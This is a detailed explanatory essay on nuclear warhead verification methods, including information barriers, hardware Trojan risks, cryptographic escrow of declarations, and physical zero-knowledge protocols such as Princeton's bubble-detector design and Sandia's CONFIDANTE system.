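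Britain's work with the United States further complicates the criticism. It was technically more ambitious than the Norwegian project, yet Britain did not publicise it for most of its first 15 years. A government interested only in its image would hardly have kept its best work quiet. But this also meant that the exercises Britain did publicise were the less demanding ones, which used cobalt in place of plutonium.

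## How can both sides trust the instrument and the reference warhead?

In the Norwegian exercise, the players assumed that both sides had already checked the equipment. In a real inspection, the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged the instrument to show a green light for a fake, so they would need authentication. The host would worry that the instrument was storing or transmitting secrets, so it would need certification, an assurance that the instrument is safe to use near a weapon and leaks nothing.

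Satisfying both sides is hard because whoever handles the instrument last can alter it after the other side has finished checking. The inspectors usually can't examine it again once it has measured a real warhead, since it may still contain secret data. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser) reports that people working on information barriers generally expect the host to supply the device. This makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult. Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concluded that no information barrier had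 satisfied both sides at once in thirty years of research.

### Checking the instrument

If both sides design the device together, as Britain and Norway did, the inspectors know what it should contain and can compare the finished product with the agreed drawings. But the host can secretly study those drawings for weaknesses.

One danger is a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to a chip that makes it misbehave. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues explain in the INMM workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) that a host could insert a Trojan during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping. Changes made during manufacture are probably the hardest to find. Some alter only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity, and leave the wiring unchanged. The researchers said inspectors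 had no reliable way to detect these. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) still listed tampering below the transistor level as a weakness of electronic sensors.

Both sides can test the device on a radioactive source they already know, as in the open mode of the AVNG. This should reveal faults and crude fraud, but it might miss a Trojan that activates only at a certain temperature or after the chip has aged, because inspectors can't recreate every condition.

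They can then seal the device in an enclosure that reveals tampering, like the one that protects the two computers in Sandia's TRIS. An intact enclosure suggests that nobody has opened the device since the inspectors checked it, but does not protect against a Trojan that was already inside. Norway and the United Kingdom also warned that authenticating equipment and then keeping track of it are slow and elaborate.

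Another remedy is to build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the host supplies ten copies, two of them rigged, and the inspectors take four apart. They can choose four copies in C(10,4) = 210 ways, and C(8,4) = 70 of these avoid both rigged ones. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − C(8,4)/C(10,4) = 1 − 70/210 ≈ 67%

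The inspectors then measure the warhead with one of the remaining six copies. The host succeeds only if they miss both rigged copies and then use one of them. The chance of this is 1/3 × 2/6, or about 11 percent. If the inspectors took nine copies apart, they would be certain to find at least one of the two. If the host rigged only one copy, there would still be a 10 percent chance that the inspectors used it, and they could reduce this only by asking for more copies.

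These figures assume that taking a copy apart reveals the Trojan. If inspectors recognised a rigged copy only half the time, their chance of finding one in the original example would fall from 67 to about 37 percent. With a dopant Trojan, their chance might be close to zero. The host must also be unable to switch the chosen copy before the measurement. In the 2010 exercise at AWE, both sides at times lost sight of the randomly chosen seals, and an instrument would need closer watching.

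Philippe and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to let the inspectors supply the device and the host examine it last. The device gives a single yes-or-no answer. With the inspectors present, the host uses it to measure the warhead inside a box that blocks radio signals. The host then commits to the answer, which keeps it hidden for now but prevents anyone from changing it later. After that, the host keeps the device and can repeat the measurement or take the device apart. Once satisfied that the device worked as claimed, the host releases the answer.

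This reverses the usual difficulty, because the inspectors trust a device they built and the host can examine the device for as long as it likes. The inspectors could still cheat by building a device that tested for something other than what was agreed, so that a series of passes and fails revealed something secret. The host could also cheat if the answer was no, by claiming to have found a fault and refusing to release the result. The commitment would stop the host from changing a no to a yes, but could not force it to reveal the no.

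### An information barrier on an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser tried to make authentication easier by using a computer so simple that little could be hidden in it. Most earlier information barriers were complicated. The American six-attribute system needed five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. The Princeton team's first attempt, in 2015, used a modern circuit board called the Red Pitaya. According to *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), the board's fast converter and programmable chip reduced the number of parts between the detector and the finished spectrum. But the designs of the processor and the board were proprietary, so inspectors could not fully check them.

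The team's next version, IBX II, ran on an Apple IIe home computer with a MOS 6502 processor, both made in the early 1980s. The 6502's design dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Reverse-engineering projects have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from individual transistors. Inspectors would therefore know what they should find inside it.

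Kütt and Glaser argue that such a chip is harder to rig unnoticed. It is so slow and limited that a hidden program would have very few computing resources to use. It is also implausible that someone rigged it in the factory forty years ago to defeat an information barrier not yet designed. A host might still substitute a new chip that looked old, especially since a company still makes the 6502. To guard against this, Kütt and Glaser propose examining the circuit with high-resolution X-rays or confirming the chip's age.

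IBX II compares an item with a template, using a sodium iodide detector like the one in TRIS. Kütt and Glaser built two plug-in cards for its computer. One supplies the detector with high voltage, and the other measures the electrical pulse from each gamma ray. The height of the pulse indicates the ray's energy, and the computer sorts the pulses into 256 channels. Welding rods containing thorium surround the detector's crystal and produce a peak at a known energy, which the program uses to calibrate the spectrum. The program stops after 262,144 pulses, which would take two to three minutes at the count rate expected one metre from a warhead.

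The computer then merges the channels into 12 broad energy bands and adds up their differences from the template with a chi-square test. The item fails if the total is above 100. With this many pulses, a 2 percent difference in every band would give a total of about 105, so the test is sensitive to fairly small changes. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to check instruction by instruction.

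In their trial, Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source to represent the genuine warhead and the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added to represent the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the test clearly distinguished the two.

The trial showed that a very old computer can do the necessary calculations. It did not test whether inspectors could detect a rigged one, and it involved no plutonium. The plug-in cards were new and included a commercial power module, so a host could try to hide something there. Kütt and Glaser published the card designs and say separate parts could replace the module. The prototype could also save spectra on a floppy disk, which was useful for testing but would be unacceptable to a host with a real warhead.

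Other researchers are trying to simplify the electronics. For example, *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an analogue information barrier for a system that checks whether an object contains high explosives.

### Is the reference warhead genuine?

If the reference warhead is a fake, even an instrument that works correctly will accept every copy of the fake and reject genuine warheads. This is the initialisation problem, which the Norwegian exercise left unsolved. One of the laboratories involved said afterwards, in NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), that it still had no technical solution.

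As one possible remedy, Kütt and Glaser mention taking the reference warhead from a randomly selected missile or other delivery system while the inspectors watch. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence has a strong reason to put real warheads on them. If the inspectors chose one missile at random, a host that wanted an even chance of passing off a fake would have to put fakes on half its missiles before it knew which one they would choose.

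This argument is weaker if the host has plenty of warning or plans to scrap the missiles anyway. Random selection also does not help with warhead types that are no longer deployed, and many of the warheads awaiting dismantlement may be of these types.

The host also has to remove the warhead from the missile and take it somewhere for measurement, which gives the host a chance to swap it. Inspectors would need a chain of custody, meaning seals, tags and surveillance that show nobody has swapped or altered the warhead on the way. NORSAR thought the seals used in Norway might be adequate for a short time, but that over a longer period a host with the resources of a state could exploit any weakness. Recording the template soon after removing the warhead would therefore be safer than keeping the warhead under seal for years as a reference.

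Inspectors can also check whether many items match one another. Suppose a host presents 100 items as warheads of one type, but 20 are fakes, and the inspectors choose ten at random to compare. There is about a 90 percent chance that at least one of the ten is fake, and a fake should not match the genuine warheads.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe a stricter test, in which the inspectors compare 25 items with a reference. The host prepares 26 hidden images, one for each item and one for the reference, and the inspectors pair the images with the objects at random. If one of the 25 items is a fake, the host escapes detection only if the inspectors happen to pair it with the image made for it. The researchers put the chance of catching the host at 96 percent.

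Agreement shows that the items are alike, but 26 identical fakes would also agree. Making that many convincing fakes would be expensive, since each would need the right radioactive material. The test is more persuasive if some of the warheads come from randomly chosen missiles. If those warheads match each other and the ones in storage, the host could have cheated only by filling both its missiles and its stores with the same fake. Delegates at the 2011 British and Norwegian workshop thought that inspectors could be more confident if they monitored more of a weapon's life than just its dismantlement.

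### The cryptographic escrow

To choose warheads at random, inspectors need a complete list of them. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, noted that most states were still reluctant to declare what they had. A full declaration by North Korea would give the United States a list of targets if negotiations failed.

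In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) propose that the state commit to its whole declaration at the start but reveal the entries gradually. The method depends on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. If the function is well designed, nobody should in practice be able to work backwards from a hash to the data, or to find two sets of data with the same hash. A state that publishes the hash of its declaration therefore can't change the declaration later without someone noticing.

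The researchers use a Merkle tree, which lets the state prove that one site is in its declaration without revealing the others. With a single hash of the whole declaration, it would have to reveal every entry. If there are four sites, the state hashes each entry separately. It combines the hashes of sites 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for sites 3 and 4, and then combines those two hashes into a top hash, which it publishes. To prove later that site 4 was on the list, it reveals the entry for site 4, the hash of site 3 and the joint hash of sites 1 and 2. The inspectors can then recalculate the top hash and compare it with the published one without learning anything about the other three sites.

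For North Korea, the researchers lay a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude or longitude apart. The grid covers 7 degrees by 6, so it has 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Every point has an entry in the tree, even if nothing is there, so the size of the tree doesn't reveal the number of sites. The researchers expect there to be between 100 and 200 sites.

Each entry contains a secret random number. Without it, American analysts could hash a likely entry, such as "no site here", and see whether the result matched. The entry also contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state prepared the entry after receiving that number. Each site's entry has two layers, so the state can first reveal the site's location, type and status, and keep the numbers of warheads and missiles hidden until just before an inspection.

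At the start of negotiations, the United States would receive only the top hash, which fits on a piece of paper. North Korea would agree to stop producing weapons material and not to move weapons between sites. It would then reveal one site at a time, and inspectors would visit each one to check that its contents matched the entry.

If the United States suspected that North Korea had left a site out of its declaration, it could send the coordinates, and North Korea would open the entry for that point. If the site was declared, inspectors could visit it later. If not, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing prohibited was happening there.

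The main advantage is that the state must settle its declaration before it learns what the other side knows. Otherwise it could wait to see which sites American intelligence had found and declare only those. Under the escrow, a query about the coordinates of any site it left out could expose the omission.

However, the escrow can't show that the declaration is true, because a state can commit to a false entry as easily as to a true one. Inspectors still have to check the entries, and finding a site missing from the declaration still depends on intelligence. Philippe and colleagues say that inspectors would gain more confidence by choosing sites at random, but that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. In that case, accurate entries for those sites would be weak evidence about the rest.

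Questions about suspected sites can also leak information. The United States learns from each answer whether North Korea has declared a site at that location, so with unlimited questions it could map the whole programme. The two sides would have to agree on a limit.

The escrow would fail if someone broke the hash function. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A state that could do this with its declaration might prepare two versions and decide later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining two hash functions, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment holds as long as either remains secure.

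### Tracking warheads that move

The escrow suits a freeze because it records what a state had, and where, on a particular date. But in an active arsenal, warheads move between bases and go away for maintenance. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes giving each warhead a "passport". Whenever staff move, repair or dismantle the warhead, its owner sends the other country a commitment to a new entry with the time, place and type of work. Each entry includes the previous entry's hash, so the owner can't rewrite the history without breaking the chain. The other country can't tell which warhead an entry concerns until the owner opens part of it. At agreed intervals, each side can ask to see selected details.

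Each commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the entry follows the treaty's rules and reveals nothing else. Perry gives the example of a Russian warhead that must reach its destination by rail within 72 to 80 hours. A blizzard delays the train by a day, so Russia can't produce the normal proof. It has to declare an exception and explain the delay. The United States can then accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

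In tests of a prototype, preparing a proof took about 37 minutes, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. Perry's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. The proofs require both countries to trust starting values generated during a setup phase. Anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate those values could forge proofs.

A valid proof also depends on the owner entering true information. Perry would take the entries from the databases that the United States and Russia already use to manage their warheads. He argues that both countries have good reason to keep these accurate, because false records could cause them to lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. This is plausible for warheads that the armed forces handle regularly. But if a government had never entered a small reserve in the database, the other side would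 have no commitments for those warheads to question. Perry accepts that a treaty would still need on-site inspections.

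## How can a warhead be checked without recording any secret measurement?

An information barrier records secret data and then has to hide it, which makes the barrier hard for both sides to trust. Physical zero-knowledge protocols are designed to avoid recording the data. The host prepares the detectors so that a genuine item always produces the same result, which both sides know in advance. The inspectors can then look at the result directly.

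### Proving something without explaining it

The method comes from cryptography. *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) credits Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff with introducing zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Most proofs reveal more. For example, the obvious way to prove that a large number is not prime is to write down its factors, which reveals them. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover answers a series of challenges that a verifier chooses at random. The prover can always answer if the claim is true, but will eventually fail if it is false. In an inspection, the host is the prover and the inspector is the verifier.

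A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. Completeness means a host with a genuine item will almost always pass, and soundness means a host with a fake will almost always fail, whatever tricks it tries. Zero knowledge means the inspector learns only that the claim is true. Cryptographers check this last property by asking whether the inspector could have produced the same results alone by assuming the host was honest. If so, the results can't contain the secret.

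Philippe and colleagues point out in their paper on inspection protocols that zero knowledge protects the host and soundness protects the inspector only if the party being protected follows the rules.

### The marble game

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed using a zero-knowledge proof on warheads. They explain it with a game from Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*. Suppose a host has two cups and claims that they hold the same number of marbles, which is secretly 37. Out of the inspector's sight, the host puts 63 marbles in each of two containers. The inspector randomly chooses which cup goes with which container. The host then empties the cups into the containers, and the inspector counts 100 marbles in each.

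The inspector knew beforehand that an honest host would produce 100 twice, so the count gives no information about the number 37. If the cups had held 12 marbles each and the containers 88, the inspector would still have counted 100 twice.

Suppose the host is lying, and one cup holds 37 marbles but the other only 30. Two containers of 63 would give totals of 100 and 93, so the host prepares one container with 63 and another with 70. If the inspector happens to pair 37 with 63 and 30 with 70, both totals are 100 and the lie succeeds. The opposite pairing gives 107 and 93. The host therefore has a 50 percent chance of getting caught in each round. Over five rounds with fresh containers, the chance that the host escapes every time is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, so the inspector has about a 97 percent chance of catching the lie.

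The game can also leak information. Totals of 107 and 93 suggest that the cups differ by seven marbles. If an honest host forgot to empty a cup, the inspector would count 63 marbles and learn the secret number by subtracting 63 from 100.

### Neutrons instead of marbles

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) replaces the cups with warheads and the marbles with neutrons. A generator fires 14-million-electronvolt (MeV) neutrons at an object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. At that energy, many neutrons can pass through dense metal. The result is a radiograph, similar to an X-ray image, which would normally show the inside of the warhead.

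The detectors are tubes of clear gel containing tiny droplets of a superheated liquid, which is hot enough to boil but has not yet boiled. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, it can turn the droplet into a visible bubble. Counting the bubbles gives a measure of the neutrons. The detectors contain no electronics that a host could rig or an inspector could use for spying. Old bubbles stay in the gel when the detectors are exposed again, so the host can load them with bubbles in advance, as it loaded the containers with marbles.

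*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) sets out the procedure. The two sides first select a reference warhead, preferably at random from a deployed missile, and agree on Nmax, the number of bubbles a detector would record if nothing stood in the beam. The inspector announces which warhead orientations and detector positions to use. The host knows the design, so it can calculate how many neutrons will reach each position. Before the inspection, the host exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference from Nmax and covers it so that nobody can see the bubbles.

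Suppose Nmax is 5,000. If the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 3,200 bubbles at one position, the host preloads that detector with 1,800. Near the edge of the warhead, where 4,500 would form, the host preloads 500. After the measurement, both detectors hold about 5,000 bubbles. The preloaded pattern is like a photographic negative of the warhead, and adding the positive image produces a uniform grey. An object that differs from the reference leaves darker or lighter patches.

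The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the inspected item. The host therefore cannot be sure that a special negative prepared for a fake will end up behind that fake.

### The odds with ten warheads

The inspector can also test a whole batch at once, as in the earlier example with 25 items and a reference. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) worked out the odds for any number of fakes in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*.

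If there are n objects, including the reference, and the host prepares a special negative for each of s fakes, the chance that the inspector pairs all the fakes with those negatives is 1/C(n,s). With ten objects, the chance is 1 in 10 for one fake, 1 in 45 for two and 1 in 252 for five. It rises back to 1 in 10 for nine fakes, because the host then only needs the inspector to pair its one genuine negative with the reference. A cheating host therefore has the best chance of escaping detection if it fakes either one item or every item except the reference.

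The measurement can also miss a mismatch. If this happens 10 percent of the time, the host's chance of escaping with one fake is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Philippe and colleagues thought the remaining 81 percent chance of being caught might be enough to deter cheating, and the inspector can raise it by repeating the test. These figures don't apply if the reference is also a fake.

### Why the noise matters

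A marble count is exact, but neutrons arrive at random, so repeated measurements of the same object give slightly different numbers. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a detector is expected to record 3,200 bubbles on average, its count has a standard deviation of √3,200, or about 57.

The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. If T is the average number of bubbles from neutrons that pass through the object, then:

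Preload: Poisson(Nmax − T)
Exposure: Poisson(T)
Total: Poisson(Nmax)

The secret number T cancels out of the total, so at an Nmax of 5,000, the total has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √5,000, about 71, whatever the object is. The inspector could have generated such numbers on a computer without seeing a warhead.

This works only if the preload is random too. If the host put exactly 1,800 bubbles in a detector every time, the average total would still be 5,000, but only the 3,200 bubbles from the exposure would vary. The standard deviation would then be 57 instead of 71. An inspector could estimate the variance from many measurements and work out how many neutrons had passed through the warhead. The host therefore has to create the preload with neutrons as well.

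The noise that protects the secret also limits what the test can detect. A change that shifts one detector's count by 71, or 1.4 percent of Nmax, would be hard to distinguish from noise, because about a third of counts are at least that far from the mean by chance. A shift of 212, or 4.2 percent, would be three standard deviations, and a shift at least that large happens by chance about once in 370 measurements. Collecting four times as many bubbles would halve the relative noise. Averaging the counts from several detectors also reduces noise. If a change shifted the counts of 25 neighbouring detectors by 71 each, their average would be off by five times its standard deviation of 14. The test is therefore better at detecting a moderate change over a wide area than the same change at a single point.

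A fake might also match the reference from one direction, or contain a different material that lets through the same number of neutrons, so inspectors would need to try several orientations and neutron energies. The 2014 design also includes detectors to the side of the beam, which pick up scattered neutrons and neutrons from fission. Distinguishing between isotopes of plutonium or uranium may require other kinds of measurement.

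### Simulated fakes

The first tests were computer simulations. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, modeled a container holding a simple weapon core. They assumed a hypothetical detector that started from a random number instead of a negative. The simulated images changed visibly when the researchers removed 800 grams of plutonium, replaced the metal with lead, or replaced it with an oxide containing the same mass of plutonium.

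The later simulations used bubble detectors and the British Test Object, a ball about 19 centimetres wide that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging equipment. It has shells of several materials, including 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, but no nuclear material. In the 2013 version, the ball hung inside a round container so that inspectors would not know which way it faced. The fake had lead in place of the tungsten, which let more neutrons through and made many of the counts too high.

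Glaser and colleagues compared a whole set of detectors with the expected result by taking the difference between each count and Nmax, squaring it and averaging the squares. For a genuine item, this average should be close to Nmax, which was 1,000 in this simulation. If a fake raised every count by 30, the average would nearly double, to about 1,930. The researchers set the threshold so that genuine items would fail 5 percent of the time and need another test. With that threshold and 60 to 65 detectors, fewer than 1 percent of the lead fakes passed.

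The 2014 simulations used an Nmax of 5,000 and added a test in which less material was removed. Glaser and Goldston's 2015 slides, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, show the removal of 543 grams from one segment of the outer tungsten ring, or 7 percent of all the tungsten in the ball. The 2014 paper reported that the method could tell altered objects from genuine ones with high confidence. The simulations were optimistic in at least one respect, since the 2013 version left out neutrons that would bounce off the walls and floor of a real room and add unwanted counts.

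### Metal cubes under a hood

The Princeton group then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues reported the first results in 2015 in *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They used an Nmax of only 154 because the software that counted bubbles in photographs had trouble with overlapping bubbles. They could still detect when someone had moved a large piece of metal, but they had to average five measurements to detect the smallest change.

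The 2016 experiment raised Nmax to 1,191. The "warhead" was a three-by-three grid of two-inch cubes, some steel and some aluminium, with some spaces left empty. A steel cube stopped about 44 percent of the neutrons and an aluminium one 27 percent. An aluminium hood covered the cubes, as a container would cover a real warhead. A generator producing about 100 million neutrons a second fired through a slot in a thick plastic shield, and seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind the cubes, about 110 centimetres from the source. The researchers kept each exposure to around four minutes to limit the overlap between bubbles, repeated it ten times and added up the results.

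They tested the reference pattern and four altered patterns, each with the negative of the reference. They compared each pattern's seven counts with Nmax using a chi-square test, as the earlier template systems did. A genuine item should score around 7.

| Pattern under the hood | Score | Chance of so high a score from a genuine item |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Practically zero |
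| One steel cube added | 133 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The matching pattern produced a flat result, and Philippe and colleagues found no sign that its noise revealed anything about the cubes. Three of the fakes were obvious. The result for the aluminium cube was ambiguous. Inspectors who rejected anything with a probability below 5 percent would catch it, but those with a 1 percent limit would accept it. The researchers suggested a stricter test or more repetitions for changes of this size.

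The noise was larger than the ideal theory predicts because the researchers also had to measure the reference pattern and calibrate the detectors, and both measurements had random errors. At a detector where the reference let half the neutrons through, these errors would raise the standard deviation from about 35 counts to 55. More calibration would reduce them. An error in the host's measurement of the reference also matters for secrecy, because it would appear in every negative and could become visible after many inspections.

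The experiment showed that preloading works with real neutrons and detectors. It used only one orientation, one neutron energy and seven detectors, compared with 367 in the 2013 design, and no plutonium or uranium. All the negatives came from the reference, so the experiment did not test the random pairing that is meant to catch a host who prepares a special negative to match a fake warhead. Princeton University (2016) listed other open questions, including how to look after the preloaded detectors so that both sides trust them, and whether it is safe to fire neutrons at an actual warhead.

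### What a mathematical proof can cover

A laboratory test can show that one measurement leaked nothing obvious, but it can't rule out every possible leak. Fisch and colleagues developed a formal way to analyse zero-knowledge protocols. They divide each one into a logical layer of rules and a physical layer of actual objects and operations.

In the logical layer, an ideal box stands in for a sealed container of marbles. Only the person who filled it knows how many marbles are inside, and if anyone forces it open, everyone finds out who did it. Assuming such boxes, mathematicians can prove that following the rules reveals only whether the claim is true. The proof applies to a real inspection only if the equipment behaves like the ideal version.

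The bubble detectors keep the measurement secret only if some demanding physical assumptions hold. An inspector must not be able to tell old bubbles from new ones, for instance by changes that come with age. Otherwise, the inspector could count the old ones and recover the negative. Neutrons also make some materials slightly radioactive, so the protocol lets inspectors count bubbles but not measure the radioactivity of the tubes.

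The formal analysis also exposed a small leak in an early version of the marble game, from 2012. In that version, the host prepared ten pairs of containers and put the same random number of marbles in both containers of each pair. The inspector opened nine pairs to check them, and the host poured the cups into the tenth. Suppose the random numbers ran from 0 to 999. If the final total was 12, the inspector would know that the cup had held at most 12 marbles. Such totals are rare, but over many games they would reveal the secret.

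Fisch and colleagues fixed this by giving the host a choice. Suppose the cups hold fewer than 100 marbles. For each random number r from 0 to 99, the host prepares one pair of containers with r marbles each and another pair with r + 100 each. It then uses the pair that brings the total to between 100 and 199 and destroys the other pair. If the cups hold 37 marbles and r is 80, the host uses the containers with 80 and the total is 117. If r is 20, it uses the containers with 120 and the total is 157. Every total from 100 to 199 is equally likely whatever the cups contain, so the inspector learns nothing even after a thousand games. If the host prepares ten such sets and the inspector opens nine, a cheating host has at most a 5 percent chance of success.

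The 2014 warhead design avoids the leak by fixing the expected total at Nmax. But two warheads built from the same blueprint are never exactly alike, so their results can match only within the noise. Philippe and colleagues call this statistical zero knowledge, as opposed to the perfect zero knowledge of the corrected marble game. In *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits* (2015), Fisch, Freund and Naor acknowledged that their earlier work gave no general method for proving arbitrary physical properties.

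### How a failed test can leak

If an inspected item doesn't match the negative, the final image is no longer flat, and its pattern depends on both the item and the reference. Suppose a host presents an empty container as a warhead. At a position where the real warhead would have added 3,200 bubbles to a preload of 1,800, the empty container adds 5,000, for a total of 6,800. An inspector who guesses that the container is empty can subtract 5,000 from 6,800 to find the preload, then calculate that the real warhead would have added 3,200. Doing this at every position would reveal the warhead's whole radiograph.

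In a 2015 interview with Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser argued that this was an advantage because it would deter cheating. A host that tried often enough would eventually give its own secrets to the inspector. This argument is reasonable if the host cares more about protecting its secrets than about passing off a fake. However, an honest host can also reveal its secrets by accident. If the neutron generator stops halfway through the measurement, the detector in the example ends up with 1,800 + 1,600 = 3,400 bubbles. Anyone who knows that the exposure was half as long as planned can work out the secret measurement.

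Glaser and Goldston suggested two safeguards. Under one, someone photographs the detectors after the measurement but does not develop the film yet. The host checks the detectors in private and, if they reveal nothing, releases them to the inspectors, who compare them with the photographs to check that nobody has altered them. Under the other, the host and the inspectors each take some of the detectors, and the host looks at its share first. Both methods give an honest host time to notice an accident, but they also let a dishonest host see that its fake has failed and refuse to release the results.

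### Sandia's objections

On 3 September 2014, a few months after the design appeared in *Nature*, Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise to look for weaknesses in it. The panel included specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control, and one member from Los Alamos. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes the panel's conclusions.

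The panel's main criticism was that the protocol leaves the initialisation problem unsolved, since a set of empty containers would also match. The design also requires the trusted reference warhead at every inspection, so someone would have to keep it under seal for as long as the treaty lasted or find a new one each time.

Another concern was the work needed to repeat the test. A computer can repeat a cryptographic challenge thousands of times, but each repetition here would mean loading a set of detectors, irradiating a warhead and counting the bubbles. The panel thought the measurement alone might take from tens of minutes to hours, and doubted that inspectors could do more than a few dozen per object. Using several warheads at once would help, as in the example with ten objects.

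The panel worried most about small errors in an honest inspection. If the warhead stood slightly to one side of where the host had assumed, each internal boundary would appear as a line, with too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. One measurement might not show this. Suppose a misalignment adds 20 bubbles to a detector whose normal noise is 71. After 100 measurements, the noise in the average would be about 7, and the extra 20 would be obvious. Inspectors who kept their records could piece together the outline of the warhead's parts, even though every test had passed.

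The panel suggested mixing up the detectors after the exposure, before anyone counted the bubbles. Glaser and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2013. The average squared difference would still show whether the item matched, but the inspectors would not know where any mismatch was. The panel was unsure, however, whether the overall spread of the counts could still reveal something sensitive. Mixing would also not protect the host if the beam delivered the wrong dose, so a separate detector would have to monitor the dose.

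It is also difficult to show inspectors that the system rejects fakes. They would want to see a test fail, perhaps with an object they brought themselves, but a failure could reveal the negative. The panel argued that without such a demonstration, inspectors might not be sure that any measurement was taking place.

The panel also questioned the comparison with cryptography. A cryptographic verifier normally can't use the proof to convince anyone else, because a transcript of the exchange could be fabricated. Treaty partners usually want proof they can share, since they have to convince other governments too. Cryptographers also assume that the prover wants to pass, but a state might occasionally want to fail, for example to keep its rivals uncertain about its weapons.

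Despite these objections, the panel thought that letting the inspector choose at the last minute was a valuable idea that could work with other kinds of detectors. It also thought the preloaded bubble detectors deserved separate study as a new way to make template measurements.

### Comparing two warheads without a negative

One of the panel's organisers, Peter Marleau, later led work at Sandia on a system with no preload. In the project's *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report*, Marleau (2025) argues that the Princeton design still contains a physical information barrier, because the host has to hide the preloaded detectors. Hiding them makes it harder for inspectors to check the equipment and watch the measurement.

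Sandia's system, called CONFIDANTE, places two items on opposite sides of a single detector that counts the neutrons they emit on their own. A rotating mask surrounds the detector. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the other half has solid material. Suppose each item contributes 100 counts a minute through an opening and 20 through the solid part. When one item is behind an opening, the other is behind solid material, so the total is always 120. If the second item were a fake that emitted 20 percent less, the total would switch between 116 and 100 as the mask turned. A steady count therefore indicates that the items match.

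The real mask has a more complicated pattern, so the system is sensitive to the shape of the items as well as their strength. In tests at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, researchers used it to compare arrangements of plutonium oxide hemispheres, and it could tell identical arrangements from different ones. These tests were closer to inspecting a real warhead than Princeton's tests with metal cubes.

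In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) then tried out an inspection procedure in the laboratory. They replaced the computer with a simple counter that sets off an alarm if the total falls outside agreed limits. The inspectors can examine the equipment beforehand and test it with a neutron source. During the measurement, the host turns the mask to a series of positions and the inspectors check the alarm at each one but don't see the counts.

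The researchers moved radioactive sources in circles to imitate objects of different sizes. The circles in matching pairs had the same radius of 5, 10 or 15 centimetres, while in mismatched pairs one circle was 2 centimetres larger. Over twenty trials, the alarm rates for mismatched pairs agreed with computer models' predictions within the margin of error. The researchers considered the alarm rates in their tests high enough to encourage a host to comply.

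Hiding the counts is important because even a perfectly steady total would show how strongly the two items radiate, which for plutonium depends partly on mass. The agreed limits may also reveal this, since they have to lie on either side of the expected count. Like the Princeton design, CONFIDANTE can also leak information gradually. If the detector is large compared with the openings in the mask, the count fluctuates slightly as the edges pass, and Marleau warns that data saved from many measurements could reveal design information.

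Without an outside source, neutron counts are also fairly low, especially from uranium. Sandia has built a second version, COGNIZANT, that detects gamma rays, which are usually more plentiful. Its designers wanted it to complete a useful comparison within an hour, using a mask weighing less than 50 kilograms.

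## Which other physical methods compare warheads, and what do they leak?

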